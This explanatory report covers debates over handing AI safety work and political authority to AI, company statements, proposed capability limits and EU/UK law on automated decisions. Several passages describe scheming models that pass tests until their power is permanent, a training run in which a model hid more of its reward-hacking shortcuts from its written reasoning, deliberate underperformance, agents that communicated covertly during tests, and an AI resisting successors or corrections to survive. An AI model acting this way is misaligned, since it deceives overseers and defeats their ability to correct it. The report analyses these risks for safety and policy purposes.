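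Checking philosophical or strategic work can take almost as long as doing it. Greenblatt regards this as the main difficulty, and expects testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months. An AI's success in string theory also might not carry over to a question such as whether to warn a rival government about a dangerous model.

Human safety researchers also make mistakes, and nobody can check all of their work either. But thousands of copies of one model could share the same error and do the equivalent of years of work based on it before anyone noticed.

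In an iterated handoff, flaws can also accumulate. If each system has a 5 percent chance of building an untrustworthy successor, the chance of getting through ten generations safely is only 60 percent. If the risk instead starts at 5 percent and halves with each generation, the chance is 90 percent. The idea of a Basin of Good Deference is a bet that something like the second case holds.

Nobody knows which case is more realistic. Greenblatt thinks the effort needed to keep successors trustworthy could be negligible or ten times the effort of making them more capable. AIs under pressure from a fast-moving rival might not have time for that much extra work.

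The most serious objection is that verifying an AI's trustworthiness may itself be the unsolved problem. Developers need to know whether an AI is scheming before they can safely ask it to solve the rest of alignment, but being able to tell reliably would already solve a large part of it. Greenblatt's essay does not answer this objection, because he mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately. He does say that ruling out scheming is most of the difficulty in becoming, say, 95 percent sure that a handoff will go well.

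Defenders of handoff can reply that people would only have to verify a system of roughly human ability, which is easier than verifying a superintelligence. But people would still need a way to verify that system.

### Whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted

Developers can read a model's chain of thought, a kind of evidence they don't have about their human staff. This evidence would be very valuable if it reliably revealed what the model was doing. An accident at Google shows one way it can become unreliable.

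Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report:

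| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in its solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that it did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are reliable, for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start of training, it took about 126 at the end, and the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46.

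In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The penalised run was small, Google did not use it for any released model, and the figures do not show that the model intended to deceive anyone. At the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Written reasoning can therefore be useful evidence of misbehaviour, but the absence of any sign of misbehaviour is weak evidence that there was none, especially if training has rewarded the model for reasoning that looks good. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

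Developers may also learn too late how far to trust a model's reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability did not exist yet.

### The case for an early handoff

A handoff can be early because the AI is not very capable yet, or because the developer still has plenty of time before a rival catches up. Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a reckless one, and that making the next generation of AI safe would take people 25 years. The company has to work 100 times as fast as people could. If people insist on understanding every result, AI might speed them up tenfold, which gives them two and a half years of progress in those three months. AIs that did not have to wait for people might finish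 in time.

If the company spends two months of its three-month lead training a more capable model, that model has one month left and must work 300 times as fast as people. If it can't, the company will be tempted to train an even more capable model, which leaves less time still. Testing also uses up the lead. Greenblatt wants developers to compare what another month of human preparation would achieve with what the AIs could do in that month.

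He also warns that companies may put off a handoff because it sounds frightening, but keep building more powerful models because that sounds normal. They would then take on most of the danger anyway, without the benefit of AIs working seriously on safety.

This case depends on several assumptions, any of which could be false:

- **The company is careful.** AIs cannot help much if their owners ignore them. Greenblatt imagines leaders who would rather have a 90 percent chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30 percent risk of AI takeover, than a 20 percent chance with no risk.
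- **Human checking is too slow.** Better tools for reviewing AI research would make a handoff less urgent.
- **More capable models are more likely to scheme.** The opposite is possible. A model that learns more from each example could train on fewer exercises, and people could check those exercises more carefully.
- **Nothing else will reduce the danger.** During a few months of waiting, governments might reach an agreement or the rival might run into trouble. A disastrous handoff would end those chances.

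The last assumption matters most for the timing. If a company can get more time, it has little reason to hand off work to its AIs before testing them thoroughly. When it did hand off work, it would still have reason to choose a less capable system.

### AI advisers for governments and companies

A more modest proposal is that people should keep making the decisions but use AI to make better ones. Hardly anyone in power wants AI to take over, so a takeover would probably happen because leaders underestimated the risk. Accurate advice from AI could prevent this mistake without giving AI any authority.

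A government could set up a nonpartisan agency to produce or review AI analysis, much as the Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of bills for both parties in the US Congress. Opposition parties and regulators would need equally good AI advisers, or the government would gain an unfair advantage. Legislators could also ban companies from paying AI developers for favourable answers. Officials could test advisers by scoring their forecasts of events a few months away, then favour the most accurate methods for questions about the more distant future.

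An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI's abilities as AI systems build ever better ones. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that honest AI advisers with good judgment would recognise an uncontrolled explosion as dangerous, and that people could then coordinate to avoid it. It quotes the researcher Wei Dai, who suggests that AIs might realise they are not yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy, and help people arrange a pause.

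David Mannheim adds that a model that helps build its successor is helping to replace itself, so it has a reason to hold back. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI that opposed a new model in order to survive might also resist its developers' corrections, and people would have to discount its warnings as they would those of any other interested party.

The offramp essay names three ways the plan could fail. Developers might train AIs not to voice concerns about AI development. Sycophantic advisers might tell ambitious executives what they want to hear. Or advisers might disagree, so that cautious groups slow down while others race ahead. Greenblatt shares the first worry, since an honest AI might tell a company's staff that their employer had been reckless.

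One reader commented on the essay that AIs do best in fields with plenty of data or feedback, such as maths and coding, and lag behind in philosophy and long-term strategy. To give good strategic advice, the reader argued, AIs might first have to learn as efficiently as people do, an advance that could help start the explosion they are supposed to warn about.

The plan's supporters also assume that the AI advisers will urge caution. If several well-tested systems instead concluded that rapid progress was safe, the supporters would have to take that conclusion seriously or admit that they trust AI advice only when they agree with it.

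### Should an AI be able to revise its moral beliefs?

Greenblatt wants AIs to leave the biggest moral questions to people. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought. The blogger argues that AIs with authority over important decisions should be able to change their moral beliefs after careful reflection. Otherwise, they could lock in the beliefs of people alive today, just as an AI built in 1700 to preserve its makers' values might still be defending slavery.

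Bentham's Bulldog would first require strong evidence that such AIs are not scheming. They should also be good at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and have proved themselves on lower-stakes work such as running a company. Before they make most decisions, they should be vastly more intelligent than people, whereas Greenblatt wants the least capable system that can do the job. The difference makes sense because Greenblatt's AIs would be solving a safety problem for people who remain in charge, while Bentham's Bulldog is describing AIs that would hold lasting authority.

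Letting an AI revise its values makes those values harder to verify. Developers might test an AI thoroughly and find that its values are good, but five years later it could be acting on different ones. If the new values shocked people, they would have no agreed way to tell whether the change was moral progress or a malfunction. The AI could instead offer moral arguments and leave the decision to people, but Bentham's Bulldog doubts that this would be enough, because people might not believe conclusions that differed from their own.

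An AI that does only safety research has less need to revise its morals, but it still faces some moral questions. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that lobbies a government to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Someone has to decide how persuasive it may be, and whether that limit should change if a rival AI, which it believes is scheming, is already using superhuman persuasion on the same officials.

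## Whether society should hand authority to superintelligent AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, all said people should not hand society over to AI. But some people building these systems expect that to happen, and some would welcome it. Their arguments revive an old dispute about whether those who know best should rule.

### The "silent consensus"

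Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, called this expectation "the silent consensus" in an essay and in a lecture at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which AI surpasses human intelligence and increasingly controls companies and governments. He said people in the industry do not agree that this is good but share "the intuition that it is inevitable". Ball said he despised the consensus, though he was not necessarily speaking for OpenAI. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), which launched his team's blog in August, he wrote that posts there would convey only their authors' views.

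The writer Ruxandra Teslo encountered the same expectation in San Francisco. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), she quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. Others do prefer it, a view now known as "handoverism".

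Nobody knows how many people support handing authority to superintelligent AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover and that support is even more common inside AI companies. The estimate is Teslo's personal impression, and she had moved to the city only three weeks before she published her essay.

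Supporters also want different things. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) lists five visions of handing control to AI, including "President Claude", "Night Watchman" and "God". A night watchman would presumably prevent disasters and leave everything else to people, while a god would decide where civilisation goes. Teslo reads the blogger Scott Alexander as favouring the "God" vision. Alexander wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's.

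### What the companies said

The argument became a public dispute on November 25, when Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). People familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic told Mills that some employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control.

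The article calls this "a common view" at the company in one place and the view of "some employees" in another, and gives no numbers. It also mentions an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. None of this amounts to a company position. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control of AI and that Anthropic trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

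Amodei answered the same day, writing that handing governance to AI was "a terrible idea", as quoted in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). He compared it to autocracy. According to Castro, he argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He had mixed views on letting AI complete whole tasks, such as designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he called more autonomy there "clearly desirable in many cases" and wrote that it would save lives. But he accepted that people might need to limit how far AI builds its own successors, and to slow some uses of AI so that workers could adapt.

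Some of Amodei's earlier remarks fit this distinction. In a *New York Times* interview in February, he said that people would want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions. A hospital or a car company could delegate those decisions and still take them back. He has also said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits the distinction less well. It describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using criteria derived from human values. Distributing resources is a large part of governing, though Amodei offered this as a possibility, not a plan. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

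Two of his rivals had already objected to giving AI control over society, though neither named Anthropic. On November 22, Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Altman said that if curing cancer meant losing all control over the future, AI companies had "a terrible sales pitch". OpenAI's published commitments also require powerful systems to remain "subject to human control" (OpenAI).

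Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. All these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, so their leaders may disagree more about how to describe the systems than about what to build.

Each company also had a commercial reason for what its leaders said. Anthropic had gone public six days before Amodei's post, and its shares fell below the offer price that day, so a reputation for wanting to replace human government could have hurt it financially. Anthropic had also told investors in its filing for the share sale that each Claude model speeds up development of the next, a process Amodei says people may have to limit. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic for customers, and promising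 human control is easy if the product doesn't have to change. Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately frustrated because they thought talk of turning over decisions to AI was adding to a public backlash against the industry.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people's abilities. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

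A limit requires a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next fragment of text, the task developers first train it to do. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this first stage of training and that later techniques mainly make use of it.

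OpenAI tests how well its models predict its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports the scores as a "loss", the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next fragment of code a probability of about 37 percent, and the later models gave it about 47 percent. A seemingly modest improvement in prediction can therefore accompany a very large change in what a model can do, and a company might have trouble saying in advance which score is too dangerous.

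Perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power, which would miss the gains developers keep making as they find ways to get more from the same computers. A member of the evaluation group METR made this point, while doubting that perplexity was exactly the right measure, in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 and published his company's own scores. According to The Rupture Brief, he had two main objections. The first was that each company tests its models on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. A company with repetitive code would get better scores for the same ability. The second was that a limit on this first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. Two OpenAI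 models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability because OpenAI improved o1 after the stage that perplexity measures. Kaplan warned that relying on reinforcement learning might be more dangerous. It can also teach models to game their scores, as with the shortcuts Google found.

Companies could fix the first problem by using a shared test that an outside body kept secret. The second is harder to fix because they would also need to measure finished models, which might deliberately do badly.

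Both sides also had interests at stake. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost". Many people in the industry think Anthropic is ahead, and a shared limit usually holds back the leader most. Anthropic therefore had a reason to criticize one, though that does not settle whether Kaplan's objections are right. He also supported outside evaluators working inside the companies. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

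Even a perfect measure of an AI's intelligence would not show how much authority it has. A country could give a fairly ordinary AI permanent control of its courts, or keep a brilliant one as an adviser. Limiting AI's abilities would help mainly by keeping them within the range that people can monitor, so that people can still refuse to obey it.

### Better outcomes at scale

Supporters of handing authority to AI can extend the argument for letting it drive cars or diagnose patients. If AI makes better decisions than people in one field after another, it might also run a health service, an economy or a country better. Bad government can kill far more people than bad driving. Suppose an AI in charge of a country's health policy would prevent 100,000 early deaths a year. If citizens insisted on governing themselves, other people would die as a result, including children who had no vote.

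But the country could get most of this benefit without giving up control. If legislators took the AI's advice four times out of five, and the advice they rejected was no more valuable than the rest, they would still prevent 80,000 of the deaths. A handover would save another 20,000 people, which is a lot, but the country would lose the power to dismiss the AI if it turned out to have the wrong aims or to have made a mistake that nobody foresaw. An error could then last indefinitely, instead of only until people removed the government that made it.

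Alexander's version avoids this objection by assuming that people have already established that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that. A scheming AI would do well on its developers' tests and govern well during any trial period until its power was permanent.

A defender of handing over authority can answer that human rule is dangerous too. Governments have come close to nuclear war by accident, and that risk remains if people stay in charge. A fair comparison would weigh the chance that an AI is secretly misaligned against the chance that people destroy themselves even with excellent AI advice. Nobody can estimate either with much confidence. This uncertainty favours waiting, if waiting is reasonably safe, because people can hand over authority later but may not be able to take it back.

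As with other moral questions, there is no agreed way to score a government. In *The Post-Ideological Pose* (Brock, 2026), the blogger Mike Brock objects to Amodei's prediction that ideology "will not survive the nature of this technology". Amodei was talking about support for displaced workers, which he thought both parties would come to see as necessary. Brock replies that empirical knowledge cannot settle how people should live together.

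### Competitive pressure

Companies and armies that wait for human approval may lose to those that don't, and perhaps the same is true of governments. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, says it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that betting on a future of machines has been the best predictor of organisations' success in recent decades. Roon adds that an organisation ends up devoting more of itself to that future, whatever its original goal.

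Ball takes this threat seriously. He told his Harvard audience that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". Liberal societies assume that people who work, trade and own things will have some power. If AI did all of that better than they do, a law guaranteeing people a vote might not protect them for long.

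The fact that competition might lead to a handover doesn't make one desirable, and rules can change what people compete on. A nineteenth-century mill owner who refused to employ children had higher costs than one who didn't, and no single owner could do much about it. Legislators could remove that disadvantage by banning child labor in every mill in the country. Legislators today could similarly require that a human director be able to overrule an AI that runs a company, or forbid AI systems from owning property.

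Such laws are weakest across borders. If one country's AI-run firms and armies are much more effective, other countries will feel pressure to copy them. A treaty would need some way to detect cheating. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who wants people to retain control, suggests using aligned AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The aligned systems would need to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the current path. He thinks his approach would also need a cap on the pace of progress, but he does not know how to set or enforce one.

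More pessimistically, Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handover he has seen, apart from not building superintelligence at all, is either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies know that people do not want a handover but have no better plan. If he is right, leaders who reject handover while continuing to build superintelligence are being inconsistent. Altman and Brockman partly accept this when they say they would rather not build superintelligence than lose control of it. Their willingness to act on that would be tested only if OpenAI reached a limit and a competitor went past it.

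### The claim that it is inevitable

The employee Teslo quotes thought nobody could stop superintelligence "at this point". In his view, society will not get to choose whether AI rules, so there is no point in arguing about whether it should.

Ball replies that believers have a poor record. He says that if someone had described today's AI systems to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is, and a much greater general loss of human power. People have kept their jobs through very rapid advances, so perhaps AI's abilities do not displace people as directly as the silent consensus assumes.

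This is a good reason to doubt confident timetables, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge. Ball was guessing at what believers would have said rather than citing their forecasts. Displacement could also come late and then quickly. If a job has ten parts and AI can do nine of them, the employer still needs a person for the tenth, and may hire more people because each now gets so much done. Once AI learns the tenth part, the employer needs nobody. Slow displacement before that point would therefore be little evidence of what happens afterward. Employment is also only a rough guide to authority, since an office could keep all its staff while they approved whatever the AI recommended.

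The inevitability of an outcome is also a poor reason to want it. Everyone dies eventually, but doctors still treat patients because it matters when and how people die. Even if some handover is certain in the long run, people could influence whether it happens in three years or three hundred, and what protections they have when it does.

Believing that a handover to AI is inevitable can help bring it about. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", though he describes the passage to powerful AI as inevitable. An engineer who thinks nothing can prevent a handover has little reason to design systems that people can overrule. Teslo has heard people in AI companies say they want some outside force to stop them because they cannot stop on their own. That sounds more like a failure to coordinate than something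 inevitable, and governments exist partly to solve such failures.

### Knowing better and having the right to rule

Suppose all the practical objections failed, and an AI really would govern better than people. The philosopher David Estlund's work suggests that this would still not give it the right to govern. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he examines an old argument for rule by experts:

1. Political questions have better and worse answers.
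2. Some people know those answers better than others do.
3. The people who know better should therefore have political authority.

Estlund is willing to grant the first two claims but rejects the third. He imagines a citizen replying to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly what a patient ought to eat, but the patient can ignore the advice, and the doctor has no right to enforce it. Governments do enforce their decisions, and they tax, arrest and imprison people who disagree with them. Estlund therefore thinks they owe those people a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Reasonable citizens can reject a claim that any particular group is wise enough to rule them, because they disagree about who is wise.

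An AI could weaken part of this objection. If it had cured diseases and solved famous mathematical problems, few reasonable people could deny its superior knowledge, though they could still deny that it had the right values. A Catholic and a secular liberal might both agree that an AI knew more medicine than any doctor, but neither would accept its ruling on abortion for that reason alone.

Estlund defends democracy partly for its results, since he expects it to decide better than chance. He would look for the best procedure, but only among those that all reasonable citizens could accept. His view therefore has the uncomfortable implication that if an AI would prevent 100,000 deaths a year but some reasonable people could not accept its rule, the others would have to put up with the deaths. Anyone who thinks legitimacy matters but can be outweighed will want to know how many deaths would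 outweigh it. Amodei's statement that society should "never" trade legitimacy for efficiency or security has the same difficulty.

Citizens could perhaps make AI rule legitimate by voting for it, but a vote to make it permanent is harder to justify. A vote would answer one of Teslo's complaints, that nobody has explained how most of humanity would consent. Lovely (2026) makes a related complaint about the present in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that companies are already racing to replace people with machines although "no one voted for this". A majority can legitimately choose a government for itself, but a permanent handover would also bind the minority and everyone born later. Constitutions bind later generations too, but they can usually be amended. A vote to abolish all later votes has the same problem that John Stuart Mill saw in people using their freedom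 to sell themselves into slavery, which is that the act ends the freedom that would justify it.

The philosopher John Danaher applied Estlund's ideas to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Algocracy is his word for government in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. Danaher thinks legitimate public decisions need procedures that people can take part in and understand. Algorithms may prevent this by using data collected without people's knowledge, or by reasoning in ways that people can't follow. He worries more about the second problem, which could arise even in a country whose voters and ministers kept all their formal powers, if they had to accept or reject recommendations whose reasons they couldn't understand.

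The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro, similarly fears that in five, ten or twenty years people may "just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science.

Danaher considers two responses to algocracy, or rule by algorithm, and is satisfied with neither. Resisting it gives up real benefits. Adapting to it usually means having people review the algorithm's decisions, which achieves little if the reviewers cannot understand them. One reply is that government is already hard to understand. Few voters could explain how their tax authority chooses whom to audit, and an AI could answer their questions at any hour, in plain language. But an explanation simple enough for a voter may leave out the actual reasons for a decision, and a voter who can't tell whether it does has to trust the AI that the explanation is accurate.

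### The case for letting AI take some political decisions

These objections apply to AI that governs, but they are much weaker against AI that makes limited decisions under rules people have chosen. Some philosophers think such decisions could make a society freer.

In *Rule by Automation* (2022), Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that automated decisions can protect people from the arbitrary power of officials. A mother who applies for housing support may depend on whether the person at the desk likes her. She has to be polite to him, and perhaps grateful, whatever he decides. If software applies the same published rule to every applicant, nobody at the desk has that power over her. Governments have long wanted to be ruled by laws instead of individuals, and automation could bring them closer to that goal. But some applicants would lose out, because an official with discretion can also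 show mercy to someone whose situation the rule's writers did not foresee.

This argument counts against handing authority to a superintelligence. Its appeal is that it removes discretion, and an AI that arranged the world as it saw fit would have more discretion than any official has ever had.

Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) argues that people have a right not to be subject to high-stakes political decisions that others make incompetently. A defendant would have a complaint against a jury that ignored the evidence, and citizens may have the same complaint against an electorate that does. The book is about voters, but its argument seems to extend to AI. If ministers keep mishandling epidemics and an AI would not, citizens can object to leaving ministers in charge. But the principle only rules out incompetent decision-makers. It does not give authority to the most competent one,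 so a minister who takes good advice and decides reasonably well would satisfy it.

Central banks suggest a possible middle course. Many legislatures let unelected officials set interest rates, because politicians are tempted to cut them before elections. The legislature chooses the goal, such as 2 percent inflation, appoints the officials, and can change the law. An AI could set interest rates on the same terms. Even this involves some political judgment, since raising rates quickly may lower inflation but put people out of work, and a mandate rarely specifies how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation. Officials answer for such choices in public hearings, and legislators would need some way to question the AI and replace it.

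Decisions seem suitable for AI when elected representatives can state the goal, outsiders can check the results, and a bad decision does limited damage before anyone notices. Setting interest rates partly meets these conditions, but deciding whether to go to war and drafting the AI's own mandate do not.

### Losing authority without deciding to

Society might also lose control without ever deciding to give AI authority. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could eventually leave people with no influence over the economy, culture or the state, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

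Their argument starts from why economies, states and cultures have served people at all. One reason is laws and elections, and the other is that these systems have needed people to function. An employer who treats workers too badly loses them, and a government that ruins its citizens loses its taxpayers and soldiers. AI that can do the same work more cheaply removes that need, so managers, officials and artists who keep using people will lose ground to those who don't.

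A democracy could weaken if its tax revenue came mostly from AI companies instead of its citizens. A state that gets 80 percent of its revenue from people's wages and spending would go bankrupt if it impoverished them. If it instead got 80 percent from the profits of a few AI companies, it would depend on those companies far more than on its citizens, and the companies could use their wealth to influence elections and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think pressures in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, so people could not rely on the state to protect their economic power, or on culture to protect the state.

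Oil offers a rough comparison. Many governments that depend on oil revenue are authoritarian, which fits the argument. Norway stayed a democracy after becoming rich from oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. If the comparison holds, countries would do better to secure their citizens' power before AI replaces most of those citizens' work than afterwards.

One objection is that a slow process gives people time to notice and respond. They would have AI advisers to warn them and would still outnumber the executives who benefit. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would manage to coordinate, because those who resist lose out before the danger is obvious to everyone. This is a prediction, and Ball's observation counts somewhat against it so far, since people remain necessary to most organisations. But the observation does not refute the prediction, because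 the process would look slow in its early years whether or not it ended badly.

In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato treats an incident at OpenAI as an early example of losing control of AI. He describes about 1,200 AI agents that found ways to communicate through shared infrastructure during security tests and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Their collective behavior can't be explained by looking at any single model. Fortunato argues that societies could lose control in a similar way. Each decision to give a task to an agent may be rational, but together these decisions leave people with formal authority but less actual control. Liability law would help little, because it is designed for cases with one actor, one action and one harm.

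The agents were in a test environment and nobody had given them authority, so the incident is weak evidence about government. It does show that checking systems one at a time can miss what they do together. A legislature that reviewed each delegation of authority to AI separately could make the same mistake.

### Can reversibility mark the line?

Delegation differs from handover in that people can take a delegated decision back. This is a better test than how important the decision is, since a country can safely delegate something important if it can quickly undo the delegation. But people need more than a legal right to take a decision back.

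| What people need | An AI that orders heart scans | An AI that has run a country's budget for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to end the arrangement | The hospital's managers have it | Parliament may still have it |
| People who can do the job | The hospital's doctors order scans already | The officials who knew how have retired |
| The ability to notice that something is wrong | Doctors see patients whom the AI missed | Ministers rely on the AI's own reports |
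| An affordable way back | A few days of confusion | Missed pensions and perhaps a financial crisis |

The budget AI fails most of these tests, although no law made its power permanent. Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and it can decrease without any change in the law.

Delegations to AI can also be reversible individually but not all together. For example, 20 government agencies might each delegate their main decisions to AI. Any one of them could return to human decisions within a year by hiring 500 experts, and the country has 2,000 such experts. Each agency could truthfully tell parliament that its delegation is reversible. But reversing all 20 would take 10,000 experts, so the country could reverse four at most. If the same fault appeared in every agency's AI, the country would need to reverse all 20 at once.

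Governments could test whether they could take authority back from an AI. An agency might run without its AI for a week each year, as pilots practise flying by hand, and publish the results. Legislators could make every delegation expire unless they voted to renew it, so that authority would return to people if legislators did nothing. These measures would cost money, and some people would probably die because the agency would perform worse during its week without AI. Governments facing competition would also be tempted to skip them. And the measures would not help if an AI persuaded people to renew its powers every time, whether or not it deserved them, because people could pass every practical test of their ability to take authority back even if the AI had talked them out of ever wanting to.

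The hardest case is a "night watchman" AI, whose only job is to stop anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence. The people most eager to switch it off would include those it is supposed to stop. Letting any government switch it off might leave little protection, but if nobody could, it would hold lasting power over every government. Shared control might help, for instance if switching it off required the agreement of most countries. Countries would have to settle who held those votes before the AI was switched on, while they could still refuse to go ahead.

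## Government rules and programmes on reliance on AI

Many governments limit what AI may decide without human involvement. Their rules usually require someone to approve a decision, supervise the system or hear an appeal, but seldom require evidence that this person improves the results. Some of these governments also run programmes that encourage more people to use AI.

### The European right to a human decision

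Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A bank could let software refuse a mortgage without any human involvement only if the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. If the bank relies on a contract or on consent, the applicant can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

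In December 2023 the EU's highest court made it harder for banks to use an apparent loophole in the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommended. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. But a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court therefore treated the score itself as an automated decision when a bank draws strongly on it, even if a bank employee is involved. Scoring remains legal, but only under certain conditions, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

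The court looked at what people did with the score, not at their formal power to ignore it. But a loan officer who knows that a score predicts defaults better than they do has good reason to follow it nearly every time, and the more consistently they follow it, the more automated the decision looks. An officer who overrode one score in five at random would look more involved but make worse decisions. A better test would be whether the officer had the time, information and authority to reach a different answer.

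### Britain's looser rule and Europe's unfinished reform

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with new rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A British lender no longer has to find an exception before automating most loan decisions, but it must still let applicants obtain human intervention and contest the result.

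Applicants' access to these safeguards depends on whether human involvement is "meaningful". LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, says that human review should be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture. The data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), cites evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. One council might count a clerk's glance at each file while its neighbour does not, so two people with identical claims could have different rights.

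The EU may loosen Article 22. The European Commission proposed turning it from a right into a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. National governments dropped the change from an early draft, a move the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in *The Digital Omnibus*. By May 2026 they had brought back much of the rewrite but kept the wording about a right, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026).

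The most important change concerns contracts. It is hard to argue that automating loan assessments is "necessary" if a bank's staff could do them. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, states in its May draft that a company may automate a decision even if a human could take it. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one. Barczentewicz, a critic of Europe's data regulators, complains that this clarification appears only in a recital, a passage that guides interpretation but is not binding.

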